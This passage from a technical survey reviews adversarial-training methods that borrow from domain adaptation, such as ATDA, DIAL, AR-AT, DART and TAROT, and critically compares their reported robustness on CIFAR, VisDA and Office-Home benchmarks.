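PATDA adds the same terms to training on PGD examples, generated from a random start with K = 10 steps of size α = ε/4. The table compares it with PGD-AT at the same radii as before.

| Dataset | Clean, PGD-AT | Clean, PATDA | PGD, PGD-AT | PGD, PATDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.3 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 53.0 | 60.2 |
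| CIFAR-100 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 24.0 | 30.9 |

PATDA raised accuracy under PGD by about seven points on both CIFAR datasets without lowering clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD both fell. On SVHN, both networks scored 19.6% on clean images and under every attack. This is about the share of the most common digit, so they evidently gave the same answer for every image. Song and colleagues attribute this to the small network, which had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters. ATDA trained successfully on the same network.

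The gain on CIFAR is measured against a weak baseline. Song and colleagues used plain convolutional networks and say they tuned them only enough to make them work. Their PGD-AT network had 53.0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255, while the ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained had 53.58% at twice that radius. Song and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser, which made PGD-AT less robust in Pang and colleagues' tests. The seven-point gain may therefore not carry over to a well-tuned network.

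Song and colleagues describe the baseline only as adversarial training on PGD examples, so it is also unclear whether it included clean images, as PATDA's loss does. If it did not, the clean images could explain PATDA's four-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. They are less likely to explain the gain in robustness, because when Mosbach and colleagues added clean images, robust accuracy either fell or hardly changed. There is no ablation for PATDA, so the margin loss may also have contributed more than it did in ATDA.

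The test attacks were fairly weak too. Song and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/10, starting at the clean image and without restarts. They also ran MIM, a version of PGD with momentum, for ten steps of ε/5. The steps of each attack add up to 2ε, which is enough to reach any edge of the allowed perturbation range, but both attacks rely on the same kind of gradient from a single starting point. AutoAttack, a stronger test, did not exist until 2020.

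On CIFAR-10, PATDA showed no clear gain over PGD-AT against transferred attacks. Accuracy on PGD examples made for another network was 80.1% with PATDA and 80.0% with PGD-AT. A defence that masks gradients can produce this pattern, but the transferred attacks lowered accuracy by only about three points, which left little room for improvement.

### A later test of ATDA

ATDA did much worse in a later comparison that used a larger network. In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021) trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

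| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.10 | 56.28 | 51.52 |
| ATDA | 76.91 | 43.27 | 40.08 |

ATDA was eight points less accurate than PGD-AT on clean images and eleven points less accurate under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was only three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so there is little sign of gradient masking. It also did worse than PGD-AT under attacks bounded by other norms, although it was designed to resist unfamiliar attacks.

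On MNIST, ATDA reached 93.31% under AutoAttack, about the same as TRADES (92.79%) and MART (93.30%). The table lists only 88.50% for PGD-AT, the same figure Croce and Hein measured for the 2017 contest network. But that network had a clean accuracy of 98.53%, while the table lists 99.41%, so the PGD-AT row may combine results from two networks.

Levi and colleagues do not state which attack they used to train ATDA. If they used FGSM, as in the original method, their result is weak evidence about PATDA.

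### Class-Aware Domain Adaptation

Mean and covariance are chosen in advance, whereas a domain classifier can learn which differences between clean and adversarial features matter, as DANN does for ordinary domains. It still cannot solve the problem of swapped classes, because no classifier could distinguish the two identical sets of logits in that example.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, therefore gave their domain classifier two outputs. For features φ(x), one output, d, estimates whether the image is clean (1) or adversarial (0). The other, q, predicts the class of adversarial images. The domain loss is

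L_dom = average of (d(φ(x)) − 1)² + d(φ(x′))²

Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower this loss and adjusts the features to lower it with the two domain labels exchanged, so that clean and adversarial features become hard to distinguish. (The paper's formula gives the minimisation and maximisation the wrong way round.) The full loss adds two classification terms:

CE(f(x), y) + λ₁ · CE(q(φ(x′)), y) + λ₂ · L_dom

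On CIFAR-10, both weights are 0.5. The main classifier's last layer trains only on clean images. The labels of adversarial images affect the features through q, which Hou and colleagues discard after training. They credit this design with preserving clean accuracy.

They tested 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BIM is PGD without the random start, and both attacks took 20 steps.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
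|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.66 | 25.65 | 9.26 | 7.31 |
| Clean and PGD images | 86.28 | 63.05 | 33.18 | 48.96 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 69.54 | 40.50 | 54.85 |
| Class-Aware Domain Adaptation | 86.55 | 73.93 | 71.31 | 71.59 |

A robust accuracy above 71% is implausible for this network. The best entry on RobustBench, with a far larger network and 300 million additional images, has 73.71%, though under the stronger AutoAttack. Several other figures suggest that the attacks were weak or that the method masks gradients:

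- The ordinary network kept 7.31% accuracy under PGD. Levi and colleagues' ordinary network had 0% at the same radius and number of steps.
- TRADES and the network trained on clean and PGD images were 14 to 16 points less accurate under BIM than under PGD. A random start alone should not make so much difference.
- At ε = 4/255, about half the radius, the new method's accuracy under PGD was 73.8%, only two points higher.

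The gain also nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD was 29.42%, compared with 29.29% for TRADES, though clean accuracy was 8.5 points higher. On both datasets, Hou and colleagues trained with ten steps of 0.003, or 0.03 in total, so the training attack could not quite reach the edge of the ball from the clean image.

In the ablation, the domain loss greatly improved measured robustness even without labels for adversarial images. The class output alone did less well under BIM. The ablation uses the same attacks as the main table, so these results are no more reliable than the ones there.

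Hou and colleagues also report beating ATDA by 15.7 points under PGD on CIFAR-10. They used an 18-layer network but took ATDA's figures from Song and colleagues' paper, which used a small one, so the lead cannot be attributed to the domain classifier alone.

### Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning

Levi and colleagues attached a domain classifier to existing adversarial training losses through a gradient reversal layer. They call the method Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning (DIAL). It has two main versions:

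DIAL-CE = CE(f(x), y) + λ · CE(f(x′), y) − r · (D(x) + D(x′))

DIAL-KL = CE(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x′) ‖ f(x)) − r · (D(x) + D(x′))

D is the domain classifier's cross-entropy, and r sets how strongly training pushes the feature extractor to increase it. The minus sign applies only to the feature extractor, since the domain classifier learns to lower D. Training starts with a small r and raises it gradually. On CIFAR-10, DIAL-CE uses λ = 1 and r = 2, and DIAL-KL uses λ = 6 and r = 4.

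*Adv-4-Adv* (2021) also reverses the gradient of a domain classifier, but it trains on FGSM examples and tests the network on other attacks, including PGD. This is closer to ATDA's original aim.

Levi and colleagues tested WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer residual network on the other two datasets. AA is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | SVHN clean | SVHN AA |
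|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.10 | 51.52 | 56.73 | 24.12 | 89.90 | 45.25 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 | 58.24 | 24.92 | 90.35 | 49.5 |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25 | 53.75 | 58.47 | 25.87 | 90.66 | 51.00 |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59 | 49.85 | 60.77 | 23.51 | 92.88 | 46.52 |

Without the domain classifier, DIAL-KL is essentially TRADES. Under AutoAttack, DIAL-KL beats TRADES by 0.7 to 1.5 points, and the spread between runs was below 0.2. Levi and colleagues emphasise a gain of 5.75 points over PGD-AT on SVHN, but TRADES alone provides more than four of those points.

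Training settings may explain DIAL's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10. The TRADES row matches the original TRADES network's published results, so it probably does not come from a new run with DIAL's settings. DIAL used a weight decay of 0.0007, and in Pang and colleagues' tests, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points to PGD-AT. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. There, DIAL reached 56.78% under AutoAttack and TRADES 56.17%.

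DIAL-CE mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy. Levi and colleagues say that removing its domain classifier gives standard adversarial training, but the formula would still contain the cross-entropy on clean images, which PGD-AT lacks. In their ablation on CIFAR-10, the domain classifier added 1.82 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of accuracy under PGD. So without it, the network must have had about 87.8% clean accuracy and 51.8% under PGD, while PGD-AT had 85.1% and 56.3%. Training on clean images therefore accounts for 2.7 points of DIAL-CE's 4.5-point lead over PGD-AT in clean accuracy.

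DIAL-CE's lead on clean images also explains most of its apparent resistance to unfamiliar changes. Under PGD attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm, it was 3.7 to 4.0 points more accurate than PGD-AT, slightly less than its lead on clean images. Across 18 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and fog, its average lead over the next best method was 4.7 points. DIAL-KL, the more robust version under AutoAttack, did slightly worse than PGD-AT under the same ℓ2 attacks.

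The theoretical case for DIAL has the same gap as ATDA's alignment terms. Levi and colleagues bound the adversarial loss by a sum of four terms:

- the lowest adversarial loss that any available classifier can reach
- the difference between the trained classifier and the best clean classifier
- the difference between the best clean and the best robust classifier
- the discrepancy between the two domains

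They argue that matching the features lowers the discrepancy and therefore the bound, but they treat the difference between the best clean and best robust classifiers as fixed. When classifiers act on learned features, this difference depends on those features. In the swapped example, the best classifier for the clean logits is wrong on every adversarial one, so the difference is as large as possible even though the discrepancy is zero.

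### Matching features in pairs

Comparing each image's features with those of its own copy rules out the swap, because each copy would then be far from its original. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start from a simple version of this idea. With h(x) for the features of x, their loss is

w₁ · CE(f(x′), y) + w₂ · CE(f(x), y) + γ · dist(h(x), h(x′))

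where dist is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features. They found two problems with it.

The gradient of the distance term opposed that of the classification losses for over 40% of the network's parameters. The distance can shrink because the adversarial features move towards the clean ones, which is useful, or because the clean features move towards the adversarial ones, which makes clean images harder to classify. TRADES has a similar side effect when its KL term lowers the network's confidence on clean images. Waseda and colleagues prevent the distance term from moving the clean features, h(x), by treating them as constant when they compute its gradient.

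Batch normalisation causes the other problem when clean and adversarial images share its layers, because the stored averages describe a mixture of the two and fit neither well. Waseda and colleagues give clean images separate normalisation layers during training. At test time, all images pass through the layers for adversarial images, so there is no need to detect which images an attacker has altered.

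They also add a predictor, a small network that maps the adversarial features to the clean ones before the comparison. The predictor makes training more stable. The table shows how each change affects an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple distance loss | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| Clean features held constant | 82.47 | 45.21 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 |
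| Both changes | 85.51 | 49.30 |
| Both changes and predictor | 87.23 | 49.30 |

Holding the clean features constant helped only when combined with separate normalisation. On its own, it pulled the clean and adversarial features together less strongly, and they moved further apart.

Closer alignment did not mean more robustness. With the simple loss, the average cosine between clean and adversarial features was 0.9985, the highest of all the methods tested. The full method, AR-AT, had a cosine of 0.9450, about the same as PGD-AT, but was more accurate than the simple version on both clean and adversarial images. A network can make features nearly identical partly by discarding information it needs to tell classes apart.

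When Waseda and colleagues tested an AR-AT network with the normalisation layers for clean images, keeping all other weights the same, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. Clean and adversarial images thus still behaved as two domains inside the network, even after training had aligned their features.

The full method also adjusts w₁ and w₂ automatically and compares features at several layers. The next table shows its results with 18-layer networks. LBGAT is a 2021 method in which a second network, trained on clean images, guides the robust one. SWA stands for stochastic weight averaging.

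| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.77 | 42.42 | 55.82 | 19.50 |
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 | 54.74 | 23.60 |
| LBGAT | 85.00 | 48.85 | 65.87 | 23.19 |
| AR-AT | 87.82 | 49.02 | 67.51 | 23.38 |
| AR-AT, SWA | 86.44 | 50.28 | 67.17 | 24.36 |

The PGD-AT baseline is weak here as well. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which reduces AR-AT's lead in robustness from 6.6 points to 0.5. AR-AT's clean accuracy is still 5.3 points higher, a much larger gain than most added losses achieve. On WRN-34-10, AR-AT had higher clean accuracy than Pang and colleagues' network (90.89% compared with 86.07%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (50.77% compared with 52.19%). Weight averaging raised AR-AT's robust accuracy to 54.03%, with clean accuracy at 90.06%.

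AR-AT depends on batch normalisation, so it does not apply directly to vision transformers, which use another kind of normalisation. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether splitting the transformers' normalisation layers would help.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods differ on what to align, and on whether to align features at all. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) introduces Adv-DPNP, which pulls adversarial features towards class prototypes that play the same role as ATDA's class centres. The prototypes come from clean data, so adversarial features cannot shift them as in the swapped example. Adv-DPNP improved clean accuracy over other defences by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 on CIFAR-100. It also raised accuracy under ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points, although a gain under other norms can partly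 reflect higher clean accuracy, as DIAL-CE showed.

*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) combines an optimised form of MMD with a separately trained denoiser, without adding an alignment loss to the classifier. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, it outperformed earlier methods that purify images using density estimates by at least 7.13 points in clean accuracy and 11.70 points in robust accuracy. The attack was adapted to the defence and differed from the one used in training. This result supports using MMD in a larger defence, but it does not show that aligning a classifier's features makes it robust.

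Wang, Ye and colleagues propose RAAT, which encourages features to change in proportion to the perturbation rather than making clean and adversarial features identical. Its gains were smaller on the larger WRN-28-10 than on an 18-layer network. On WRN-28-10, RAAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack over PGD-AT from 50.96% to 51.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.27% to 27.81% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of PGD-AT's.

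AR-AT and RAAT take nearly opposite approaches to features, yet each improves on its own PGD-AT baseline. With 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, AR-AT was much more accurate on clean images (67.51% versus 58.53%), while RAAT was somewhat more accurate under AutoAttack (25.65% versus 23.38%). However, the two results come from different training code and schedules.

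## Robust training for an unlabelled target domain

PGD-AT uses each image's label twice. The attack raises the loss for that label, and the weight update then lowers the same loss. When only the source domain has labels but the network must be robust on the target domain, both steps need a substitute for the target labels.

A wrong pseudo-label does more harm in the update than in the attack. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the pseudo-label "cat". The attack moves the image away from "cat", perhaps towards "dog", so the training example is easier than it should be. The update then trains the network to make the mistake robustly, predicting "cat" for the image and everything near it.

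Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, tested whether attacks need true labels. They trained networks with attacks against either pseudo-labels or true labels, and a teacher model supplied the training targets in both cases. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday objects in four visual styles, robust accuracy was 66.6% with pseudo-labels and 66.8% with true labels. Finding good training targets is therefore a harder problem than finding good labels for the attack.

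### Source labels only

The simplest approach is to run PGD-AT on the source images and hope that the robustness carries over to the target domain. Wang and colleagues tried this on VisDA-2017, where the source images are computer renderings of 12 kinds of object and the target images are photographs. At ε = 2/255, the network classified 36.2% of clean photographs correctly and 28.5% under AutoAttack. Its main weakness was the change of domain, since it misclassified most photographs even without an attack.

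Adding UDA to the same training addresses that weakness:

CE(f(x′_S), y_S) + alignment loss between x′_S and x_T

Here x′_S is an attacked source image and x_T is a clean target image. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this combination raised clean accuracy to 57.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.2%. Lo and Patel (2022), in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested the same combination on VisDA with DANN, using FGSM in both training and testing with ε = 3 (presumably 3/255). Accuracy under FGSM rose from 21.2% with DANN alone to 27.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.2% to 62.9%.

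The small gain is unsurprising, because the network never trains on an attacked target image. The alignment loss also pulls the features of clean photographs towards those of attacked renderings, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy on clean images.

### Pseudo-labels for the target

Another approach first trains an ordinary UDA model, the teacher, and uses its predictions as labels for the target images. A second network, the student, then learns from these images with PGD-AT or TRADES. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, give a simple bound for this approach:

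student's robust error ≤ disagreement under attack + teacher's clean error

The student's robust error on the target domain is at most the teacher's error on clean target images plus the disagreement between the two models. The disagreement is the share of target images for which an attack can make the student's prediction differ from the teacher's clean prediction. The bound holds because an attack can make the student misclassify an image only if the student's prediction differs from the teacher's or the teacher was already wrong. If the teacher misclassifies 20% of the images and attacks cause disagreement on 10%, the student's robust error is at most 30%. The difference between the domains affects the bound only through the teacher's error.

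Experiments with this approach gave very different results. With labels from a DANN teacher, Wang and colleagues' PGD-AT student reached 69.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on VisDA. Its clean accuracy was 77.7%, higher than the teacher's 73.0%. Lo and Patel also used DANN labels and a ResNet-50, but got only 33.1% clean accuracy and 27.1% under FGSM. They attributed this to wrong pseudo-labels, but that cannot be the whole explanation if labels from the same UDA method worked so well for Wang and colleagues.

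Lo and Patel used a one-step attack, added source and alignment losses, and left clean target images out of their loss. Wang and colleagues used five PGD steps, started from a trained DANN network, froze its batch-normalisation layers and tuned the settings on labelled target images. Freezing those layers may matter, because Lo and Patel observed that batch normalisation has a large effect on robustness in UDA, but neither study separates the effect of freezing from the effects of the other differences.

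Yang and colleagues' results also favour pseudo-labels. They ran PGD-AT on pseudo-labels from a fixed teacher and compared it with three more elaborate methods, RFA, ARTUDA and SRoUDA. PGD-AT had the highest average robust accuracy on all four benchmarks.

### Robust features from ImageNet

UDA networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead started from weights adversarially trained on ImageNet, then ran ordinary UDA without any attack. They did not expect this to work, because earlier studies had found that transferred robustness survives only if the features stay frozen, and UDA changes the features.

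Much of the robustness remained. The VisDA experiment used CDAN, a version of DANN whose domain classifier also receives the class predictions. Accuracy under 20 PGD steps rose from 0% to 41.67%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.23% to 68.00%. Without domain adaptation, the same robust initialization gave 6.64% robust accuracy.

Robust feature adaptation (RFA) is a method for recovering clean accuracy. The network starts from weakly robust weights and is trained to imitate several more robust ImageNet networks during unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA). For each network, RFA measures how similar the features are for every pair of images in a batch. It compares these similarities instead of individual features because two networks may represent the same information in a different order.

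For a batch of b images, let Q be a layer's activations, with one row per image. The matrix QQᵀ then contains a similarity for every pair of images. If the order of the features changes, Q changes but QQᵀ does not. RFA scales each row of QQᵀ to length 1, which gives G_T for the robust teacher and G_S for the student, and adds

‖G_T − G_S‖² / b²

for each chosen layer to the source classification and alignment losses. This loss needs no labels, so it works on both domains.

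The table shows results with MDD, a UDA method that *TAROT* also builds on. "PGD" is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 3, again presumably meaning 3/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary start, clean | Ordinary start, PGD | Robust start, clean | Robust start, PGD | RFA, clean | RFA, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 88.31 | 1.70 | 80.72 | 67.54 | 84.21 | 74.31 |
| VisDA | 72.20 | 4.03 | 67.72 | 39.50 | 72.90 | 47.66 |
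| Office-Home | 67.91 | 5.81 | 63.30 | 43.42 | 65.37 | 51.13 |

RFA's advantage over the robust start depends on the UDA method. With MDD, RFA does better on both measures, but with DANN on VisDA its robust accuracy is 34.11%, compared with 38.21% for the robust start.

RFA's robustness also falls quickly as attacks get larger. Yang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack on Office-Home and measured accuracy of 43.49% at ε = 4/255, 26.84% at 8/255 and 8.49% at 16/255. Their student model, trained with pseudo-labels on attacked target images, had 44.38% accuracy at 16/255.

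### ARTUDA

Lo and Patel wanted to train on attacked target images without an external teacher. Their method, ARTUDA, uses the network's own clean prediction as the training target, much as TRADES does. The attack looks for the x′_T that maximises

KL between f(x′_T) and f(x_T)

and training lowers the same divergence while treating the clean prediction f(x_T) as a constant. Only the prediction on the attacked image therefore moves towards the other. They also tried the L1 and L2 distances between logits, but accuracy under FGSM was 15.8% and 26.0%, compared with 35.0% for KL.

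The choice of images to align also mattered. The table shows VisDA results from the development experiments, in which every version except the first includes the KL term.

| Training | Aligned pairs | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DANN | Clean source, clean target | 73.2 | 21.2 |
| KL term | Clean source, attacked target | 67.1 | 35.0 |
| KL term | Clean source, clean target | 67.3 | 27.5 |
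| KL term | Clean source with both kinds of target | 73.0 | 39.4 |
| KL term and attacked source images | Clean source, attacked target; attacked source, clean target | 62.8 | 42.3 |

Aligning the source with both clean and attacked target images improved clean and robust accuracy together. Lo and Patel explain that the prediction on the clean image serves as the label for the attacked image, so better adaptation to clean target images also produces better labels. Adding attacked source images raised accuracy under FGSM by another 2.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 10.2 points.

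On VisDA, a 20-step PGD attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary DANN to 0%. Adversarial training on the source domain raised accuracy under this attack to 13%, and the full version of ARTUDA reached 41%.

Yang and colleagues point out a weakness in using one network as both teacher and student. Adversarial training tends to lower the network's clean accuracy, which makes its training targets worse, and the effect grows with ε. Their tests are consistent with this. On VisDA, ARTUDA had 10.73% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured 58.9% clean and 46.2% robust accuracy at 2/255.

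### SRoUDA

In 2023, Wanqing Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher's job back to a separate network in SRoUDA. The method alternates between two steps:

1. The student trains with PGD-AT on target images that the teacher has labelled.
2. A meta-learning step fine-tunes the teacher to improve its pseudo-labels.

The second step adapts a 2021 technique called Meta Pseudo Labels, in which the student's performance on labelled data guides the teacher's updates. SRoUDA also masks random parts of the images during training.

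Updating the teacher did not reliably improve robust accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Office-31 at 8/255, SRoUDA reached 22.36% robust accuracy when adapting from digital SLR photos to Amazon product images, while a student with a fixed teacher reached 71.81%. On VisDA, Wang and colleagues' version of SRoUDA reached 51.2% under AutoAttack, 18 points below PGD-AT with fixed pseudo-labels. They used the same image augmentation for every method, so SRoUDA ran without its random masking, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

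### A bound on robust target error

Wang and colleagues criticised ARTUDA and SRoUDA for lacking a theoretical basis. They derived DART, a divergence-aware training method, from an extension of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, under which the target error is at most the sum of the source error, half the domain divergence and the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier can achieve.

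The divergence in that bound compares how often two classifiers disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers of the kind in use.

To see why this is useful, let h be the trained classifier and h* the one with the lowest joint error. The bound follows in three steps:

1. If h misclassifies a target image, then h* misclassifies it too or the two disagree on it.
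2. The rate at which they disagree on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence.
3. They can disagree on a source image only if at least one of them is wrong about it.

Adding up these errors gives the original bound. Wang and colleagues apply the same argument to attacked target images x′_T and obtain

robust target error ≤ source error + max [ divergence(x_S, x′_T) + 2 · joint error(x_S, x′_T) ] + sampling error

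The maximum runs over all allowed perturbations of the target images. The coefficients are twice those in the original bound because the proof first maximises the joint error and half the divergence separately, and the sum of two separate maxima can be up to twice the maximum of the sum. The sampling error comes from using a finite number of images and shrinks as that number grows.

**Source error.** This is the error on clean source images. The theorem does not require the network to be robust on the source.

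**Worst-case divergence.** An attack can make target images look less like source images to the network. Aligning only the clean images does not prevent this.

The **worst-case joint error** is small only if a single classifier can do well on both clean source images and attacked target images. This error is usually assumed to be small, but that assumption is riskier under attack. If perturbations move the target features of each class to where another class's source features lie, as in the earlier example with swapped logits, no classifier of those features can be right on both domains. Wang and colleagues therefore try to reduce this error during training.

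### From the bound to divergence-aware DART

To avoid training a separate best classifier at every step, Wang and colleagues use the network in training instead, whose joint error cannot be lower. The bound then becomes

robust target error ≤ 3 · source error + max [ divergence + 2 · target error on x′_T ] + sampling error

This step makes the bound mostly uninformative. The right-hand side now contains twice the robust error on the target sample, and that error is essentially the quantity on the left, so the inequality would hold even without the other terms. The theory can guide the choice of loss terms, but it does not guarantee that the resulting network is robust.

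With pseudo-labels ŷ in place of the true target labels, the training objective is

minimise CE(f(x_S), y_S) + max [ λ₁ · Ω(x_S, x′_T) + λ₂ · CE(f(x′_T), ŷ) ]

Each term of the bound has a counterpart:

| Term in the bound | Term in the objective |
|---|---|
| Source error | Cross-entropy on labelled source images |
| Worst-case divergence | Ω, an alignment loss such as DANN, MMD or CORAL, on attacked target images |
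| Worst-case joint error | Cross-entropy on attacked target images with pseudo-labels |

PGD maximises the whole expression in brackets, so it attacks alignment and classification together. If the source images are photographs and the target images are sketches, PGD with DANN searches for changes that make a sketch harder to classify and easier to recognise as a sketch. ARTUDA also aligns attacked images, but its attack does not include the alignment loss. With MMD or CORAL, Ω depends on the statistics of the whole batch, so the best perturbation of one image depends on the perturbations of the others.

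The pseudo-labels come from a separate copy of the network, which starts as an ordinary UDA model. The current network's clean accuracy on the target is checked periodically, and if it has improved, the current weights replace the copy's. In the experiments, this check used a small labelled set of target images, which strict UDA does not allow. Wang and colleagues say that UDA studies often tune settings this way, and that the results are an upper limit for cases without such labels.

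### Which parts of divergence-aware DART matter

Wang and colleagues removed or changed one part of their method at a time on three pairs of domains. SYN contains computer-generated digits, and MNIST-M contains MNIST digits on colourful backgrounds. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. The last two rows are separate baselines that update pseudo-labels in the same way.

| Training | SVHN → MNIST | SYN → MNIST-M | Photo → Sketch |
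|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-aware DART | 98.2 | 66.5 | 79.5 |
| No divergence term | 90.8 | 44.8 | 76.1 |
| No pseudo-label term | 81.2 | 53.3 | 60.6 |
| Pseudo-labels never updated | 85.1 | 55.5 | 75.4 |
| Pseudo-labels from the current network | 95.9 | 63.4 | 67.9 |
| PGD-AT on target pseudo-labels | 90.2 | 58.4 | 75.9 |
| TRADES on target pseudo-labels | 96.6 | 63.1 | 76.1 |

Removing the pseudo-label term lowered the score by 13 to 19 points. On two of the three pairs, this drop was larger than the one from removing the divergence term. Keeping the first set of pseudo-labels throughout training, instead of updating them, lowered the score by 13 points on SVHN → MNIST and 11 on SYN → MNIST-M.

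The ablation probably overstates the value of the divergence term. On SYN → MNIST-M, the version without it reached 44.8%, below the 58.4% that plain PGD-AT reached on target pseudo-labels. The main difference between the two is that the ablated version also trains on clean source images. Without alignment, the source loss may make the features less useful for the target domain, or the model's low accuracy may have kept the pseudo-labels from improving. The full method beats TRADES on pseudo-labels by 1.6 points on SVHN → MNIST and by 3.4 points on each of the other pairs. These smaller margins are a better estimate of what the whole objective adds to a good pseudo-label method.

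The method also works with other alignment losses. On Photo → Sketch, it reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with MMD and 76.5% with CORAL. Also attacking the source images raised these figures to 76.6% and 80.3%, but lowered the DANN result from 79.5% to 77.7%.

### TAROT's robust margin disparity

Yang and colleagues derived a different bound, in which the attack affects only one term. The bound extends margin disparity discrepancy (MDD), which measures the difference between domains by how strongly two classifiers disagree.

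The margin of a classifier f for a label is that label's logit minus the largest other logit. A function Φ converts the margin into a penalty, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less, 0 for a margin of at least ρ, and falls in a straight line in between. The robust margin disparity between f and a second classifier f′ is

average over x of max Φ( margin of f at x′ for the label that f′ gives x )

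The maximum runs over all x′ in the ball around x. Suppose ρ = 2 and f′ labels a clean image "dog". If f still scores "dog" 0.5 above the next-highest class under the worst attack, the penalty is 0.75. If the attack makes f predict another class, the penalty is 1.

The bound is

robust target error ≤ clean source loss + (robust disparity on target − clean disparity on source) + λ

where the clean source loss applies Φ to the true labels and λ is the joint loss of an ideal classifier f* on clean images from both domains. The disparities compare f with f*.

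The proof shows why the source images need no attack. f misclassifies an attacked target image only if its prediction differs from f*'s label for the clean image or that label is wrong. The attack therefore affects only the disparity on the target. On clean source images, the disparity between f and f* is at most the sum of their losses, so adding this sum to the bound and subtracting the disparity cannot lower the bound, and the inequality still holds.

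The ideal classifier in Yang and colleagues' bound only has to be right on clean images, whereas the one in Divergence-aware DART's bound must also fit the attacked target images. Yang and colleagues' λ is therefore closer to the quantity that ordinary UDA already assumes to be small.

Because f* is unknown, the theory allows for the worst possible f′. In practice, a second output layer plays this role. It learns to agree with the main output layer on source images and to disagree with it on attacked target images, while gradient reversal trains the features to prevent this. The full TAROT loss is

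CE(f(x′_T), ŷ) + α · [ CE(f(x_S), y_S) + discrepancy ]

with pseudo-labels ŷ from a fixed MDD teacher. Setting α = 0 leaves plain pseudo-label training, so the second part shows what alignment adds. The attack maximises only the cross-entropy, and the discrepancy reuses the same attacked images to save time.

On Office-Home at 16/255, this version had an accuracy of 68.29% on clean images and 46.80% under AutoAttack. Attacking the source images as well lowered these accuracies to 67.63% and 44.24%.

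### The case for robust pretraining

TAROT's finite-sample bound has an extra term, 2εL/ρ. L is the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the outputs can change within the perturbation ball. Adversarial training lowers L, so Yang and colleagues argue for starting from a robust ImageNet network.

The measured constants are far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. On one Office-Home task, adversarial training with pseudo-labels reduced the average constant from 6,654 to 1,015. Even with the lower value, the extra term at ε = 8/255 is about 64/ρ. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would be informative only if the margin ρ were above 64.

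The experiments make a stronger case. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack for the three Office-Home tasks with photographs as the target.

| ε | TAROT, robust start | TAROT, ordinary start | Pseudo-labels, robust start | Pseudo-labels, ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| 8/255 | 68.4 | 25.6 | 67.5 | 1.7 |
| 16/255 | 41.7 | 0.8 | 39.5 | 0.1 |

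At the two larger radii, the starting weights matter far more than the choice between TAROT and plain pseudo-labels. The robust starting weights came from ImageNet training at a radius of only 1/255, so they probably did not provide most of the final robustness at 8/255. They may instead have helped training start, since Yang and colleagues report that without them, the training loss did not fall on some tasks at large ε. At 2/255, the radius Wang and colleagues used for their main results, the robust weights add only two to three points.

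### TAROT on DomainNet and unseen domains

DomainNet is the largest of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, with about 600,000 images in 345 classes. They used five of its domains, including clip art, paintings and photographs, and tested all 20 source-target pairs at ε = 4/255. The table gives averages over these pairs.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
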